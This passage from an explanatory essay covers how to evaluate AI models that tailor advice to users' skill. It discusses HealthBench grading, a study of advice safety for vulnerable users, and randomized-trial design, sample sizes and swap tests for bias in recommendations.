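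For the potter, though, a test without any AI would be too strict, because the agent will usually be available when log-in breaks. The potter must be able to notice, without help, that the agent's repair is unsafe. To test this, the assistant could show two repairs, one of which exposes customers' addresses, and ask which to accept. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of passing one such drill, but only a one-in-eight chance of passing three in a row. Someone who spots the unsafe repair 95% of the time has about an 86% chance of passing all three.

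The plan should also include conditions for going back a stage, as diabetes guidance does for patients whose circumstances change. If the potter's sister looks after the server and then moves abroad, the hosted service may again be the better choice. With the conditions written down, the potter can notice this without waiting for the assistant to ask, and can argue with any that seem wrong.

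## How can one test whether tailoring helps?

Developers already test how well AI models answer laypeople and professionals, most prominently with OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on the benchmark, which has 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A typical conversation has 11 criteria (*ClinConsensus*, 2026).

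### What HealthBench measures

A second AI model checks each reply against the criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. A negative score counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a clinician whose patient has hemophilia, a clotting disorder, and keeps bleeding into a joint despite treatment.

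| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends a specific dose of the missing clotting factor | +8 | No |

The reply gets −3 points out of a possible 25, so it scores zero on these criteria. The dosing criterion suits a professional, who can give the drug. In another conversation, a layperson demands to know the cause of a headache but won't give any details. A reply to that person earns 5 points if it answers the question and recommends seeking professional advice.

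Both criteria come from other parts of HealthBench, but one of its seven themes, *expertise-tailored communication*, tests whether the model adjusts its language and depth of explanation to laypeople and professionals. Published scores on this theme are mostly for small models. The best of the six models in *MedPsy* (2026) scored 79.3% on the theme and 55.3% on its harder conversations, though the grader was different from OpenAI's.

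Larger models have improved quickly on HealthBench as a whole. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

The medical benchmark HealthBench Professional can't measure whether a model adapts to laypeople, because every user in it is a clinician. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical AI models, had switched to it by November 2026 because its predecessor, HealthBench, no longer separated current models well. The new benchmark has 525 questions from clinicians. OpenAI released it alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. The ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 on patient communication and 55.5 on clinical decision-making. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both, with 82.0 and 63.6. *InclusionMed* has no benchmark designed mainly for patients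 and the public.

The grading is also imperfect. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a reply met a criterion. OpenAI's grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found widespread flaws in the criteria of three clinical benchmarks, including criteria that combine several demands. The headache criterion seems to have this flaw, since a reply that answers the question but doesn't recommend professional advice gets no credit for the answer.

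Even perfect grading would assess only the reply. A reply can earn credit on HealthBench for explaining carbohydrate counting clearly, but the score doesn't show whether the patient then injected the right dose. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that researchers train and evaluate medical AI on human opinions and intermediate measures, while neglecting what happens to patients after treatment.

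### Rating advice for a particular person

A reply can also look safe until the rater knows who will follow it. For *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals in finance and health care described imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness, isolation and technical literacy. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered general questions that gave no personal details. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, both with and without the client's profile. The table shows the average ratings across the three models.

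| What the rater knew | Financial advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| The user had low vulnerability | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| The user had medium vulnerability | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The user had high vulnerability | 3.0 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the ratings fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". But the researchers had told the rater it could take a point off for high vulnerability and add one for low vulnerability, so part of the gap may come from that instruction. They also didn't check the ratings against human experts' judgments.

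In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, adding the five facts that professionals considered most relevant narrowed the gap between the two kinds of rating from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from more than 2 points to about 1.4 in health. Telling the assistant more seems to help, but a rater who knows only what the user wrote may still miss some risks.

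A test of tailoring has to separate vulnerability from incompetence, by comparing people with similar finances and different skills. One of the study's examples involves both. James, a delivery driver with two children, earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards, and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model tells him to put it in a savings account while he thinks, and only then to pay off expensive debts. If his cards charge 20% and the account pays 4%, leaving $3,500 in savings costs him about $47 a month. An accountant with the same finances would lose just as much. Kempermann and colleagues also worry that the model's talk of Treasury bills and ladders of bank deposits would leave James unable to decide, and that objection does concern competence.

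### A trial of the two strategies

To find out whether beginners and experts need different strategies, researchers would have to assign strategies at random and compare the results. They could run such a trial for mealtime insulin in type 2 diabetes.

1. Before anyone gets a plan, each patient estimates the carbohydrates in ten meals and works out the doses. The researchers have already decided which scores count as beginner and expert.
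2. Within each group, the researchers randomly assign half the patients to set doses and half to carbohydrate counting.
3. Everyone gets an equally clear explanation and equal help, so that only the strategy differs.
4. The researchers follow all the patients for a year, including those who give up on their plan.

The 2008 trial randomly assigned patients to these two methods, but its average results can't show whether skilled and unskilled patients needed different methods. The Dominican experiment with rules of thumb came closer, but it measured business owners' skill by their schooling and previous training instead of testing whether they could keep accounts.

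The payoff model shows why a trial should report more than the average effect. Switching from the simple strategy to the complex one lowers beginners' payoffs by 16 points and raises experts' by 32, so with equal numbers of each the average gain is 8. Someone who saw only that average would recommend the complex strategy to everyone, which would leave the beginners, half of the group, worse off.

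### How many people does it take?

Measuring how the difference between two strategies varies between beginners and experts usually takes a larger trial than measuring the average difference. Suppose N people take part, half beginners and half experts, with half of each group using each strategy. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of results among people in the same group using the same strategy.

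- The estimate of the average effect has a variance of 4σ²/N.
- The estimate for beginners alone uses half as many people, so its variance is 8σ²/N. The same goes for experts.
- Subtracting one group's effect from the other's adds their variances, which makes 16σ²/N.

Detecting a difference in effect between groups takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of equal size, because the variance of the estimate is four times as large. Cherlin, Bigirumurame and colleagues (2023) give four times as the minimum in *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials*.

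In the payoff model, however, the effects on beginners and experts differ by 48 points, six times the average effect of 8. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so this trial needs 4/36, or a ninth, as many people to detect the difference as to detect the average. The table assumes that σ is 40 points and that the researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

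| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 8 points | About 780 |
| A difference of 8 points between groups | About 3,140 |
| A difference of 48 points between groups | About 90 |
| A reversal: beginners lose 16 points and experts gain 32 | About 390 |

To establish a reversal, the trial has to find that the complex strategy clearly hurts beginners and clearly helps experts. A difference of 48 points is not enough, because it could also mean that both groups gain but experts gain more. The trial needs most of its 390 people because the beginners' loss is the smaller effect and therefore harder to detect.

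These numbers assume that the researchers can measure competence perfectly. If their skills test puts only 80% of people in the right group, the "beginners" include some experts, and the group's average loss falls from 16 points to 6.4. The trial then needs at least 2,450 people to detect the reversal. If the test is right only two-thirds of the time, the loss disappears. Time spent on a good skills test may therefore save the researchers from recruiting thousands of people.

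Trials should also recruit beginners and experts in roughly equal numbers. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the smaller group largely determines how uncertain the estimated difference between groups is. A trial with 950 beginners and 50 experts would estimate this difference slightly less precisely than one with 100 of each. Small groups are a common problem. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of fairness in clinical risk models, calculated that it needed about 8,000 patients per group to reliably detect a gap of 0.05 on its fairness measure, but the median group had 308.

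Some statisticians would be cautious even about a clear reversal. When a subgroup's result runs against the overall one, *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) recommends treating it as a hypothesis for another trial and relying on the overall effect until then. This is sensible if researchers choose the subgroups after seeing the data, since about one in twenty meaningless comparisons will look significant by chance. But here, relying on the overall effect would mean giving beginners a strategy that harms them. Researchers should choose the groups and the test for a reversal before the trial begins, and repeat the trial if the stakes are high.

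### Testing the assistant's own choices

Even if a trial finds that beginners and experts do best with different strategies, tailoring may not help in practice, because the assistant may misjudge who is a beginner. A further trial should test tailored advice with those mistakes included. Half the users would get the single strategy that did best on average in the first trial, and the other half would get whatever the assistant chose for them.

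In the payoff model, an assistant that classifies 80% of users correctly averages 71.2 points, compared with 68 for recommending the complex strategy to everyone. Detecting this 3.2-point advantage would take about 4,900 people, whereas detecting the crossover took only 390.

The researchers could run a smaller trial by letting the assistant classify everyone and then randomly assigning strategies only to those it calls beginners. Everyone else gets the complex strategy under both policies, so the policies differ only for this group. In that group, the simple strategy is better by an average of 6.4 points, so the trial needs to follow at least 1,225 people, chosen from about 2,450. But this works only if the classification itself doesn't harm users. If the assistant asks questions that annoy people or make them leave, experts are affected too, and only the full trial would detect that harm.

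The full trial should include a third group, which gets the simple strategy by default along with a sentence about the complex one. If that group does as well as the tailored one, the assistant doesn't need to judge anyone's competence.

Models change faster than a one-year trial can finish. Results about the two strategies should last longer than results about an assistant's classifications, which researchers would need to check again for each new model. But the results about strategies can also go out of date if a new model takes over the steps that beginners used to get wrong.

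### Swap tests

Some checks don't need any users. In a *swap test*, researchers send an assistant two versions of a request that differ in only one respect. To look for the kinds of bias that earlier studies found, they would change the user's style or identity and hold ability fixed. For example, the user in both versions might want a web shop and show the same skill by correctly identifying an unsafe repair to a log-in system. One version is in fluent technical English, and the other has spelling mistakes or mentions that the writer is 70. The assistant should recommend the same kind of shop in both cases.

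An assistant that recommends a hosted service to everyone would pass that test without judging competence. The researchers should therefore also run the reverse test, keeping the user's style the same and changing the user's ability. If the user now chooses the unsafe repair, and skill matters to the project, the recommendation should change.

Assistants also vary their answers at random, so researchers need to know how often the recommendation changes when the prompt stays the same. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts HealthBench for Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, but regrading alone changed 7.3%. Likewise, if an assistant changes its recommendation in 12% of pairs of prompts that differ in spelling and in 9% of pairs of identical prompts, spelling probably accounts for only about 3 percentage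 points.

### Choosing what to measure

A single score can hide who lost and how. A trial should report at least four outcomes separately, shown here for mealtime insulin.

| Outcome | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Episodes of severe low blood sugar | Throughout the year |
| Forgone gain | How much better blood sugar control was with the other strategy | After six months and a year |
| Satisfaction | Patients' ratings of the advice and of living with the plan | After the conversation, and after a year |
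| Later skill | Doses worked out without help | After a year |

Forgone gain is the easiest effect to overlook. A collapse after a wrong dose is obvious, but a skilled patient on set doses can't see how much better they would have done by counting carbohydrates. Only a comparison with similar patients who count can show the difference. A trial that measures only harm will therefore tend to favor simple advice for everyone, while one that measures only average blood sugar may miss a few dangerous episodes. Researchers should decide in advance how much improvement in blood sugar would justify a given increase in dangerous episodes.

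Researchers should report users' satisfaction but shouldn't use it to decide whether tailoring helps, because people usually rate advice before they have tried to follow it. In the Copilot data, novices tended to be more satisfied with expert-level answers, but such answers don't necessarily lead to plans that novices can carry out. A second rating a year later is more informative if the researchers also track down the people who gave up, since satisfied users are probably more likely to reply.

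Simulated users can also mislead. A model playing a beginner may imitate a beginner's lack of knowledge, but it doesn't get tired, lose interest or panic when prices fall. If researchers program it to forget one injection in ten, the trial's result will depend on that guess. In the chess experiments, a strong program that had been weakened was a poor stand-in for weak human players. Simulated users are still useful for swap tests, because researchers are studying the assistant's behavior there, and for finding obvious faults before real people take part.
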